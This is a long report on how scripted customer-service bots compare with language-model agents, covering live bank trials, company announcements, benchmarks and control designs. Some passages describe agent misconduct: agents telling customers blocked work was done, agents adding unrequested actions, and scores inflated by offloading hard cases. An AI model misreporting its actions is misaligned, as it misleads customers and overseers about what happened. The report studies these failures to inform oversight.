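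The Senate bill, introduced by Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, responds to worries about both AI and jobs moving abroad. A company that moved its call centre overseas could lose access to federal grants and loans, and a caller who asked for a person would be entitled to one in the United States. A well-trained employee in Manila wouldn't meet that requirement, so part of the bill has little to do with whether customers get help.

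The EU AI Act comes closest to separating scripted bots from other systems. Its definition of AI covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. A keypad menu therefore falls outside the definition, but Telenor's speech router would probably fall inside it because it relied on a trained model. The disclosure duty rests on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and runs it under its own name. A shop that buys a finished bot can mostly leave disclosure to its supplier, while one that commissions its own assistant and gives it the shop's name may become the provider.

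### What companies object to

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to a package of AI bills before the New York City Council in October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argues that broad definitions of terms like "chatbot" could cover routine customer-service tools that pose none of the risks of the most powerful AI systems. He adds that several of the bills would make companies comply with standards nobody has written yet, and that local rules on top of state ones would burden small businesses in particular.

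Tomkowitz was writing about the Council's bills, but the complaint about definitions also applies to the customer-service rule. The department deliberately chose a broad definition because it is concerned with customers who can't get a refund or correct a bill, and a keypad menu can block them as effectively as a language model can. The objection is stronger for rules about false statements, where the risk does depend on the technology, since a company can check a whole script in advance.

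The point about small businesses is stronger. A two-person repair shop with a recorded menu has nobody to answer when a caller presses 0. Under the city's proposal it could offer an e-mail address or a callback instead, which costs little. But it would still have to keep the yearly counts, and a cheap telephone system may not record who called twice within 72 hours.

For larger companies the main cost is staff. Letting customers reach a person helps only if that person can do something about the problem. Brinsa imagines a company whose customer gets past the bot and reaches an employee with no power to reverse a charge, and says the company has "staffed the dead end". Employees with the authority to approve refunds cost more than those without it.

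## Scripted bots and language-model agents compared in real use

A company can find out what a language-model agent adds by randomly assigning customers to either the agent or its scripted bot. Few companies have published such a test. The most detailed one comes from the bank whose refer-a-friend bot Stoianov and colleagues set out to replace. Customers can earn a bonus for referring a friend, and they contact support when, for example, the bonus is late or missing.

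### The tree and the agent

The old bot was a decision tree that used classifiers and text patterns to choose the branch. It covered 29 intents with 20 prewritten scenarios. Routing, lookups and answers were in separate blocks, so anyone who extended the script also had to maintain the links between them.

Stoianov and colleagues report no live results for the intermediate version, in which a language model chose among the fixed branches, so it's unclear how much of the later improvement a better choice of branch alone would have achieved.

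The final agent has no branches. The model starts with the conversation so far, the date, the service rules and an index of the bank's documents about the programme. At each step it either calls a tool or ends its turn by answering, asking a clarifying question, handing the customer to an operator, or returning the conversation to the bank's general routing if the subject has changed. Before answering, it drafts a reply, checks it against the records it has fetched, and corrects it.

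Suppose a customer writes that a friend got a card two weeks ago but the referral bonus hasn't arrived. The agent can list the customer's referrals, open the one for that friend, see that the friend hasn't completed a required step, and look up the rule about that step. If the referral is missing from the list, another tool searches the bank's systems and returns a scripted reply that the agent must quote word for word. The surrounding software blocks the third identical request to a tool and stops the model after 16 requests.

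### Eight days of live traffic

The main test ran for eight days. The tree handled 17,552 conversations and the agent 17,745.

| Measure | Decision tree | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Conversations in which the customer asked for an operator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Handoffs after a technical failure | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Messages per conversation | 15.1 | 7.9 |
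| Operator time per conversation | 110 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 (could be chance) |

The automation rate rose by 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of just over one point. Customers also came back less often, so the agent didn't get its higher rate by making people give up.

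The difference in repeat contact shrank from 5.2 percentage points after two days to 2.9 after five. Between the second and fifth days, 10.9% of the agent's customers came back for the first time, compared with 8.6% of the tree's. The agent may have delayed some second contacts rather than prevented them. According to the bank's documents, a referral's status can take 96 hours to update, so a customer who is told this has no reason to write again the next day but may well do so on the fifth.

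Customers asked for an operator equally often with both systems. If every request led to an operator and none overlapped with the technical failures, the tree sent another 23 conversations in 100 to staff and the agent sent another 7. Nearly all the gain would then come from conversations in which the customer hadn't asked for a person and the tree had no further options.

The share of conversations that reached an operator almost halved, but operator time fell by only a third. Operators spent about 375 seconds on each conversation the agent passed on, compared with about 300 on each one from the tree. This is presumably because the agent had already dealt with the easier ones. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the automation rate would leave too few people for the remaining cases.

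Satisfaction didn't improve, although the agent made fewer mistakes and needed half as many messages. Only about one conversation in ten received a rating, so a small change in either direction would be hard to detect.

### Approved sentences and wrong questions

Many companies regard a script as the safe choice because staff can approve every reply in advance. The bank's professional assessors tested this belief by reviewing 747 interactions without knowing which system handled each. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category.

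| Error | Decision tree | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action unrelated to the customer's need | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| Question unrelated to the customer's need | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Advice unrelated to the customer's need | 4.4% | 6.6% (could be chance) |
| Failure to address the customer's frustration | 2.1% | 0.7% (could be chance) |

Most of the decision tree's errors came from doing something the customer didn't need, and the wrong reply could still be accurate and approved. For example, a customer might ask why a bonus hasn't arrived and get a correct explanation of how to invite a friend.

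BT's confirmation question in Leicester caught most mistakes of this kind before they led to a wrong transfer. A web bot that shows a stored answer as soon as it picks a branch has no such check.

The assessors' categories cover relevance and tone, so they don't measure how often the agent invented facts. In an earlier nine-day trial of several agents, assessors checked 800 conversations for each trained agent. They found factual claims that the agent's sources didn't support in 0.6% of answers from the version the bank later chose, and in 5.0% of answers from a version trained to copy a stronger model.

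At these rates, the tree would take about 171 irrelevant actions in 1,000 conversations, while the agent would take 15 and make about 6 unsupported claims. The tree would be safer only if one unsupported claim did more harm than about 26 irrelevant actions. That threshold drops to about 3 for the version that copied a stronger model, assuming it took irrelevant actions equally rarely. The rates come from separate reviews, so the calculation shows only the rough scale of the difference.

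Whether 26 is a high bar depends on the subject. A customer can usually recognize an irrelevant answer and ask again, but an invented deadline looks like a real one. Stoianov and colleagues illustrate the danger with a constructed example in which the agent reads that a referral's *status* updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the *bonus* will arrive within 96 hours. The customer loses little, because the error doesn't change when the bonus arrives. But if an agent misstated the deadline for disputing a card payment, the customer could lose the right to a refund.

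The assessors also found critical errors, the most serious category in their rules, in 0.7% of 722 segments of the agent's conversations, or about five. The bank had set a limit of 5%. Stoianov and colleagues don't report a critical-error rate for the tree, so the test doesn't show which system made fewer critical errors.

### The work behind the agent's low error rate

The bank started from a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, that did badly without training. On 500 past conversations that the tree had passed to operators, an automated judge flagged 68.6% of the model's text answers for unsupported claims, distortions of the evidence or broken service rules. Rewriting the instructions with an automated search lowered the figure only to 58.6%.

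Training the model on human operators' replies, the obvious remedy, would teach it to state facts it can't check, because operators can see records that the agent can't. The team therefore had a program split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each claim in the agent's documents and customer data. It found full support for about three-quarters. Editors and developers used the rest to find gaps, and they added missing facts, including the 96-hour rule.

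The team then trained the model on 4,270 past conversations. For each one, the model produced eight attempts, and another model scored them. Apart from some adjustments, the score for a text answer was

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p measures how well the agent's evidence supports the answer, and c measures how many of the operator's verified points the answer includes. An answer with full support that covers half of those points scores 1 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.65. One that covers all of them but has a support score of 0.6 gets only 0.6. The model therefore earned more for a careful partial answer than for a complete one padded with guesses. The adjustments rewarded it for consulting the right documents and penalised it for breaking service rules, such as telling an invited friend how large the other person's bonus was.

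| System | Answers the judge flagged | Automation in the nine-day trial | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | not measured | 63.3% | not reported |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, instructions only | 16–18% | 85.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained to copy GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained with the score above | 8.6% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

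The two trained versions in the last rows differ by about two points in automation, but one made critical errors more than three times as often as the other. A company that compared them only by closed conversations would consider them nearly equal.

The flagged rates depend heavily on the judge. When the team replaced its usual judge, GPT-5.5, with Kimi K3, the rates for the two trained versions fell from 13.6% and 8.6% to 4.5% and 1.5%. All four judges the team tried ranked the two versions in the same order. The 68.6% is therefore good evidence that the untrained model was much worse, but a poor estimate of how often that model would mislead real customers, who also ask easier questions.

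The agent's job was also unusually safe because its tools could only look things up. It could give a customer wrong information about a bonus, but it could not pay, cancel or change one. The test therefore provides no evidence about agents that can move money.

The bank replaced the whole system at once, including the documents, the tools and the software around the model, so the 17.5 points don't measure the model's effect alone. The search for missing referrals, which the tree lacked, can explain at most 2 points, because the agent used it in only 2% of conversations. Better documents may explain more. Some of the facts the editors added might also have improved the tree if anyone had written branches for them.

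The test covered one subject in one language for eight days. In four full weeks of monitoring afterwards, automation stayed between 84% and 88%. Reviewers found errors of some kind in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%, compared with 9.3% during the test. The earlier figure came from only a few hundred of the agent's interactions, so the true rate may have been close to 12% during the test too. Average satisfaction was about 4.1, lower than in the test. No customers were left on the tree for comparison, so the cause could be the agent or a change in what people were asking about.

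### Other tests against scripted bots

T-Tech, the company that ran the referral test, has also tried giving a model less freedom. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, trained a small model on recordings of what operators clicked and typed. The model works in the operators' software and proposes the next step. A second model scores each step that affects the customer, such as sending a message. If the score is above a threshold, the software carries out the step; otherwise the step waits for an operator. BT used the same principle in Leicester, though only for the caller's first request.

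Borovkov and colleagues randomly assigned about 77,000 customers to this system and 77,000 to a scripted bot for 32 days. Operators spent an average of 105 seconds per customer with this system, 16% less than the 125 seconds with the scripted bot. Reviewers who didn't know which system had handled a case found no significant difference in how correctly it was resolved.

In a separate test, the same system saved 39% of operator time compared with operators working without automation. The two tests had different customers, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but the gap suggests that scripts were already providing much of the possible saving. A company that had no bot and credits its new agent with the full 39% is probably including savings that a decision tree could have made.

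In an earlier phase, operators also reviewed the model's proposals, accepting 87% of its button clicks but only 51% of its messages. Borovkov and colleagues estimate that 37% of all rejected proposals were acceptable, so some of these rejections were matters of taste. Even so, the model learned to follow the operators' procedures more reliably than to write their messages.

Scripts did better in a test at an online shop for household goods, reported in *MindFlow*. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2025), who work for the supplier Xiaoduo AI, randomly assigned shoppers to a rule-based bot or a language-model agent. They scored each one by dividing the number of its messages that staff judged appropriate by the total number of replies from the bot and staff.

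| Subject | Rule-based bot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about products | 31.4% | 89.8% |
| Orders and delivery | 64.6% | 65.2% |

The language-model agent did far better than the scripted bot on product questions, where the shop's stored answers were incomplete and often out of date. It did little better on orders and delivery, because the script already covered the fixed facts that customers wanted. Gong and colleagues report an average improvement of 93.53%, but this is the mean of a 186% gain on product questions and a 1% gain on orders and delivery, and it is far from both.

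Another weakness of their measure is that it rewards a bot for sending more messages. If a bot sends two good messages and an employee sends one, the bot scores 67%. If the bot needs ten messages for the same problem and the employee still has to send one, it scores 91%. Gong and colleagues also don't report how many shoppers took part. The contrast between the subjects is still informative because both bots were scored the same way, and it fits what Ingka and the pizza companies had left to their bots.

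The bank's decision tree handled many referral questions badly, even though they look like simple lookups, as parcel questions do. This is probably because a parcel has one status, while a referral bonus depends on who invited whom, which offer applied and which steps the friend had finished.

### Procedures inside the agent

A company can also move only partway from scripts to a language model, as the bank did for a while. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a service bot in which a fixed sequence of steps gathers help articles and rules, and a language model then picks one entry and one of three actions (answer, ask or hand off). Ordinary program code limits how often the bot may ask for clarification. In a review after launch, this bot was right in 89.5% of sessions, compared with 79.0% for an older bot that only searched the articles. This comparison is weaker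 than the bank's because the company didn't assign customers at random and neither bot was a decision tree.

On 309 test questions, the search step put the right article in its first 50 results 97% of the time, but in first place only 56% of the time. Switching to a different language model changed the final accuracy by less than a point. When the bot answered wrongly, it usually had the right answer available but failed to pick it out, which was also the decision tree's problem.

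*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports live tests of five agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers. One of them answers "Where is my card?" and can send a replacement. Its first version could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could also check delivery records and reissue cards, and they followed a written procedure adapted from the one human staff use. The agent greets the customer, fetches the tracking data, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers a new card if nothing else works.

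Those changes raised the share of customers who needed no employee by 29 percentage points. They also raised the agent's net promoter score, the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would not, by 37 points. The agent started as a limited language-model bot, so these figures don't show an advantage over a script. They suggest that a language model benefits from following steps that people wrote, much like a script, while choosing its own wording. Nubank changed several things between versions, so it's impossible to say how much the written procedure contributed.

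Letting agents take actions required new safeguards. A model that gets no reply from a tool may call it again. Nubank therefore built its tools so that repeating a request for a replacement card has no further effect. It also wrote fixed sequences of lookups in ordinary code so that the model can't do them in the wrong order.

Nubank's agents still scored below its expert staff in all five areas. The gap was 1 point for managing cards, 10 for deliveries and 24 for overdue debts. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a company can raise its agent's score by quickly passing difficult or angry customers to human staff. This lowers the automation rate, so a score published without that rate can mislead.

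### When people supervise the agent

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared an agent with human staff at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In August 2024 they randomly divided 647 service workers into two groups. One supervised an agent on standard problems and handled the other chats themselves, while the other handled all chats themselves. The staff followed decision trees with prescribed replies, and a rule-based bot had already failed to solve the customers' problems.

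On the standard problems, chats in the agent group were 17% shorter. Customers in that group were about as likely to come back within seven days with the same issue, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower out of 5. At the bank, customers rated the agent about the same as a decision tree. The two results suggest that people liked these agents about as much as scripts and less than staff, even when the agent solved as many problems. The Taobao agent dates from 2024, and a newer model might narrow the gap.

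Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that staff had handled alone.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +19% | no clear change | no clear change |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (could be chance) |
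| Software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

Handoffs to human workers worked when the agent met something it couldn't do, but went badly when the software waited until the customer was upset. In the second case, workers replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation.

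This part of the study is less reliable than the main result. The researchers matched chats by type of problem, customer and worker, but they chose one group because its customers were frustrated, and the matched chats may not include unhappy customers. Some of the frustrated customers would have been angry with an employee too, so the last row probably overstates the harm.

With the agent taking some of the load, the workers switched between customers less often, and ratings for the chats they handled themselves were slightly higher, by 0.09 points. An estimate of the agent's value that counted only its own conversations would miss this benefit.

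### What companies announce

Most companies publish much less about their agents than these researchers do. A director at T-Mobile, the American phone company, told a conference in May 2026 that voice AI now answers half of the company's customer-service calls (Shibu, 2026, *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’*). T-Mobile also counts more than 200,000 AI conversations a day. Neither figure shows whether callers got what they wanted, since a system can answer every call and still pass most of them to staff.

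The same director said that T-Mobile at first stopped customers from taking screenshots of its chatbot so that they couldn't post its mistakes on Reddit, but the chief executive overruled the decision. Moffatt used a screenshot to win the case against Air Canada, so a ban would have helped protect T-Mobile from legal claims as well as embarrassment.

AT&T, which tested open-prompt routing on live callers in the 1990s, has now replaced its rules-based routing with language models and analysis of customers' histories. Google Cloud's *AT&T elevates customer experience with Gemini Enterprise for CX and BigQuery*, a supplier's success story, credits the change with resolving 20% more enquiries automatically. But the AT&T vice-president it quotes describes "about 20% better containment", and containment counts calls that never reach a human agent, whether or not the problem was resolved. It is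 also unclear whether the 20% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the old system contained half of all calls, the new one might contain 60% or 70%. The $150 million a year in savings is also hard to attribute to the new routing, because AT&T runs 150 internal AI tools as well.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats within a month of launch and doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat enquiries. That is better evidence that the assistant solved customers' problems than a count of closed chats, though the figure had no comparison group. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents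 again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and withdrew the cuts.

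Both sides could have been right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls grows by more than that. But even without any growth, taking 2,000 calls a week didn't justify the decision, because at ten minutes a call that is about 330 hours of work, or roughly nine full-time jobs.

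## Tests of language-model agents that must follow a procedure

A live test like the bank's needs thousands of real customers, some of whom get wrong answers. Researchers can test an agent more cheaply on customers played by another language model. They can give every agent the same requests, make a tool fail on purpose, and check each action against the company's procedure. But simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

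### How a simulated test works

The best-known test is tau-bench, launched in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. "Tau" stands for tool, agent and user. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), each test of this type has a database of invented customers and orders, tools that read or change it, a written policy, and a list of tasks. Each task describes a customer and what the agent should do.

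Suppose a phone company's test includes the customer with the $38 roaming charge. The model playing her is told that she was at home all March and wants both the charge and the late fee removed. The agent gets tools for looking up bills and issuing refunds, and a policy that allows refunds for mistaken roaming charges but not for late fees. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct result, in which she has a $38 credit and still owes the late fee. An agent that refunded both would fail, even if the customer was satisfied.

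Tau-bench also checks whether the agent told the customer any facts the task requires, such as a price, according to *Counsel* (2026). *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that the agent must refuse in some tasks, so an agent that gives in to a persistent customer fails those tasks.

A simulated customer should have only the information a real one would have. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) therefore hides the agent's reasoning and tool calls from the model playing the customer. Otherwise that model might thank the agent for a refund the agent had never mentioned. The benchmark also lowers an agent's score for attempting a forbidden action, even if the tool rejects it. A company whose software blocks such attempts might care less about them, but they show what the agent would do without the block.

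Comparing databases can miss mistakes in the order of steps. An agent that reads out a balance and then asks for proof of identity leaves the same records as one that asks first.

### Scores in late 2026

Tau-bench's three older subjects are airline bookings, retail orders and technical support for mobile phones. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) corrects a scoring fault in the English test and adds a Japanese version. The table shows some of its results. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B are open models, which companies can run on their own computers.

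| Model and language | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, English | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2, English | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, English | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, Japanese | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |

The telecom test can no longer separate the best models. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, is 99.1%.

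Sierra responded with a harder test, set in banking. The agent has to find the rules itself in 698 documents, and an average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. For a disputed card payment, for example, it may have to find the dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the right order. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4%. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, and the next two models are within a point of it. The leaderboard may use different settings from Sierra's, so the rise from 37.4% is only approximate.

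Even when Sierra gave the best model of March 2026 exactly the documents it needed, so that it didn't have to search, the model passed only about 40% of tasks. Some models did everything required and then added something the customer hadn't asked for, such as a fraud report alongside a replacement card.

Sierra also reports how often a model passes the same task four times in a row, which was 20.6% for GPT-5.5. If every task had been equally hard, with a 37.4% chance of success each time, the figure would have been 0.374⁴ ≈ 2%. The model must therefore pass some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time. A company could give the agent only the kinds of request it handles reliably.

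Voice makes the older tasks much harder. When Sierra launched *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reasoned before answering passed about 85% of these tasks. Voice agents passed 31% to 51% with clean sound, and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and poor connections. They failed most often because they misheard a name or an e-mail address and couldn't confirm who was calling, which kept them from doing anything else. Automated phone lines had the same trouble with account numbers in the 1990s.

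### Faults in the tests

Some tasks have no right answer. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid. In one type of invalid task, the customer has several payment cards and the brief doesn't say which to use, so the agent can only guess.

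These faults matter most for the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of its attempts on six faulty airline tasks and 95.1% on 41 sound ones, so the faulty tasks accounted for about two-thirds of its failures on the 47 tasks.

The scoring fault, by contrast, made weak models look strong. The test treated an empty reply as a technical problem, retried up to three times, and then left the attempt out of the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, gave empty replies in half of its airline attempts and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted empty replies as failures, it scored 28.7%. Automation rates can also make a weak bot look strong when customers give up.

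Simulated customers make mistakes too. In the Japanese retail test, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 attempts. A second model reviewed these failures and attributed 23 to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. The agent scored 82%, but might have scored as high as 92% with a better simulated customer.

Most simulated customers are also patient and cooperative. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a variant of tau-bench with impatient ones, but no variant simulates customers like those on Taobao who were already annoyed when an employee took over from the bot.

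### The whole procedure at once, or one step at a time

A company that wants its agent to follow a procedure can put the whole procedure in the model's instructions, or it can run the procedure as a state machine, the design behind the old telephone scripts, and give the model only the current step. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about telecoms, online shopping and loan applications.

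JourneyBench grades the route the agent takes as well as the result. Each conversation has a required sequence of tool calls, and each call needs certain values, such as an applicant's number. The score for one conversation is

correct values ÷ required values, if the agent made exactly the required calls in the required order, and 0 otherwise.

The overall score is the average over all conversations. If a loan application requires three calls with six values in total, an agent that makes all three calls and gets five values right scores 0.83. Skipping the risk check brings the score to 0, even if the customer should have got the loan.

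In some conversations, a tool fails or the customer can't supply a detail, so the required sequence ends where the agent can't properly continue.

| Situation | GPT-4o, whole procedure | GPT-4o, state machine | GPT-4o-mini, whole procedure | GPT-4o-mini, state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| A detail is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
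| Average over the three subjects | 0.564 | 0.717 | 0.437 | 0.649 |

When nothing goes wrong, giving the model the whole procedure works as well as using a state machine, for both models. When a tool fails, the model with the whole procedure often continues as if the tool had worked. The state machine stops, because it moves on only if the tool's output meets a written condition. This advantage is large enough that the small model with a state machine beats the large model without one.

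The state machine helps less when a detail is missing, because the model still fills in the values. The model sometimes copied values from the instructions. For example, it entered a customer's credit score as 700, the figure in the tool's sample entry, instead of 720.

The tie doesn't hold for every model. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.234 with the whole procedure and 0.504 with the state machine even when nothing went wrong. The strict scoring may also favour the state machine, since an agent that sensibly retried a failed tool would have scored 0 for the extra call.

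Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which sells automated agents to call centres. The company uses the state machine in production to handle more than 6,000 calls a day. Like T-Mobile's figures, this number doesn't measure whether callers got what they wanted.

All four models in the test date from 2024. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and got the opposite result. They ran 200 simulated conversations for each design and subject, and had a model rate each conversation from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of conversations rated 3 or lower for completing the procedure.

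| Subject | Steps in the procedure | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Technical support for Zoom | 14 | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5.0% | 17.0% |

The same model played the agent and the customer and rated the conversations, so it might have preferred its own freer style. A second rater, GPT-4.1, also preferred the whole procedure in 11 of 15 comparisons and never clearly preferred the other design. The whole procedure cost about a third more per conversation (22 cents instead of 17 for insurance claims) because the model read all 55 steps every time it replied.

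Newer models may need less help, but the two tests also used different state machines. In JourneyBench, ordinary program code chose the branch by checking a tool's answer against a condition, such as whether the risk level was acceptable. Dennis and colleagues had a language model choose the branch from the conversation so far. That model could misjudge the customer, as the classifiers in the old decision trees did. The insurance procedure has six such branching points. If a model chose correctly 97% of the time at each one, its errors there alone would produce a failure rate of about 17%.

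Their conversations also involved no tools, whereas in JourneyBench the state machine had helped most when tools failed. Dennis and colleagues accept that a controller may still be useful when an agent works with databases. The two results are consistent if a state machine helps when code can read the next step from a record, but hinders the agent when the next step depends on what the customer meant.

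Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation*, propose a design in between. A program builds a flowchart from a company's past conversations and puts the whole flowchart in the model's instructions. The model must state at every turn which box it has reached, but no outside software checks whether that is correct.

### Telling the model, or stopping it

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much outside control an agent needs. Their agent managed a ten-step purchasing project over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. Similarly, a customer who asks about a replacement card she has already ordered wants to know when it will arrive and doesn't want a second one. The agent passed only if it made no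 mistakes in the whole conversation.

| What the agent had to work with | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist of finished steps | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction such as "already done" for each request | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, plus software that blocks wrong actions | 98% | 98% | 95% |

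An accurate checklist helped surprisingly little. In one conversation, the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE" and then repeated it. Agents that kept their own list did better than agents given the accurate one (70% versus 55% for the larger model without reasoning). Hong and colleagues' rule that the model must name its current step might help for the same reason.

Blocking software worked about equally well with every model, because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions. It does need correct records, and each request must be matched to the right step. When the researchers had another model reword the users' requests, the matching program's accuracy fell from 100% to about 97.6%, or about one mistake per 44-turn conversation. The success rate fell from 100% to 78% with blocking, and from 92% to 58% for the agent that got only instructions, because that agent followed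 the wrong ones.

Blocking an action can also mislead the customer. In 70 of 86 cases where the software blocked an action by the smaller model, the agent's message still implied that the work was done. A customer would have found out only when the card didn't arrive. Telling the agent about the block before it finished its reply eliminated the problem.

Zhang and colleagues turned tau-bench's airline policy into rules that block forbidden actions. The larger model's pass rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of conversations with a wrong change to the database fell from 54% to 35%. The remaining wrong changes broke none of the rules. The agent had presumably changed the wrong booking or misunderstood the request, which no list of forbidden actions can prevent. The smaller model rarely tried anything forbidden, so blocking made no difference to its score.

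In another test, the agent had to judge from ordinary text whether it was time to take an action. Blocking lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%, because the software refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

### A model that can't write its own sentences

Debt collectors in Thailand may not mention a debt to anyone except the debtor, so a single wrong sentence can break the law. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) describe a telephone agent they built for this work, which can say only sentences the client company has approved. The model listens to the caller and picks a sentence by number from a list, which has 57 sentences in one typical procedure. Ordinary software then fills in the amount owed from the company's records. The model can also call a few tools, such as one for looking up an account after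 the caller has confirmed their name.

A lawyer can read all 57 sentences before the first call, as with an old telephone script. Unlike a script, the agent doesn't need a trained intent for every reply a person might give. But it can still choose the wrong sentence, and telling the debtor's brother about a balance breaks the law even if the sentence was approved.

The client's computer was too small for a large model, and the company didn't want to send debtors' data elsewhere. The researchers therefore trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 2,506 generated conversations covering 297 invented procedures. They kept changing the names of tools and the numbers of sentences so that the model had to read each procedure rather than memorise it.

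One test of a language model used 43 scripted calls under four procedures the model hadn't seen. It passed 15 calls before training and 40 afterwards. On a procedure unrelated to anything in its training, it went from passing 8 of 21 calls to passing 18. Even before training, the model correctly used what callers told it in nearly every check. It was weaker at applying the company's own rules, and recorded the correct outcome in only 22 of the 43 calls before training, compared with 40 afterwards.

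A model three times as large passed 37 calls with no training, only three fewer than the trained model. Repeated runs of the same model differed by one call, so the two models were close to equal. Training mattered here because the larger model didn't fit on the client's machine.

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues wrote each procedure as a single file, from which software produced the model's instructions, training conversations and tests. An error in the file could therefore spread to all three, and the agent could learn the error and still pass the test. When the researchers checked the files and what the software had made from them, they found 11 defects, 8 of which the tests had exposed. One of these had disclosed the balance to an unidentified caller in about 1% of the generated conversations, which the law forbids.

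The tests missed the other three. In three procedures, for instance, a caller's silence led to a code for a successful call.

In the typical procedure, a program could check only 8 of the 35 rules. The other 27 were ordinary sentences that the model might or might not follow. The agent's near-perfect score covers only the rules a program could check. The tests also used typed text and scripted callers, so they don't show how the agent handles misheard speech or a debtor who shouts.

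### Ways to divide the work

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) lists thirteen ways to combine a language model with rules that software can run. Four of them cover most of the designs companies consider for customer service.

| Design | What the rules guarantee | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules pick the step, and the model words it | The agent can't skip a step if code can read the conditions | Somebody must maintain every branch, and customers may not follow the order |
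| The model proposes an action, and rules check it | Actions that the rules forbid never happen | The rules can't make the agent do the right thing, and a faulty rule blocks good work |
| The model picks an approved sentence | A person has read everything the agent can say | The agent has no answer for a question outside the list |
| The model only classifies, and rules decide | The same answers always lead to the same decision, and staff can see why | Somebody must adjust the rules whenever the model changes |

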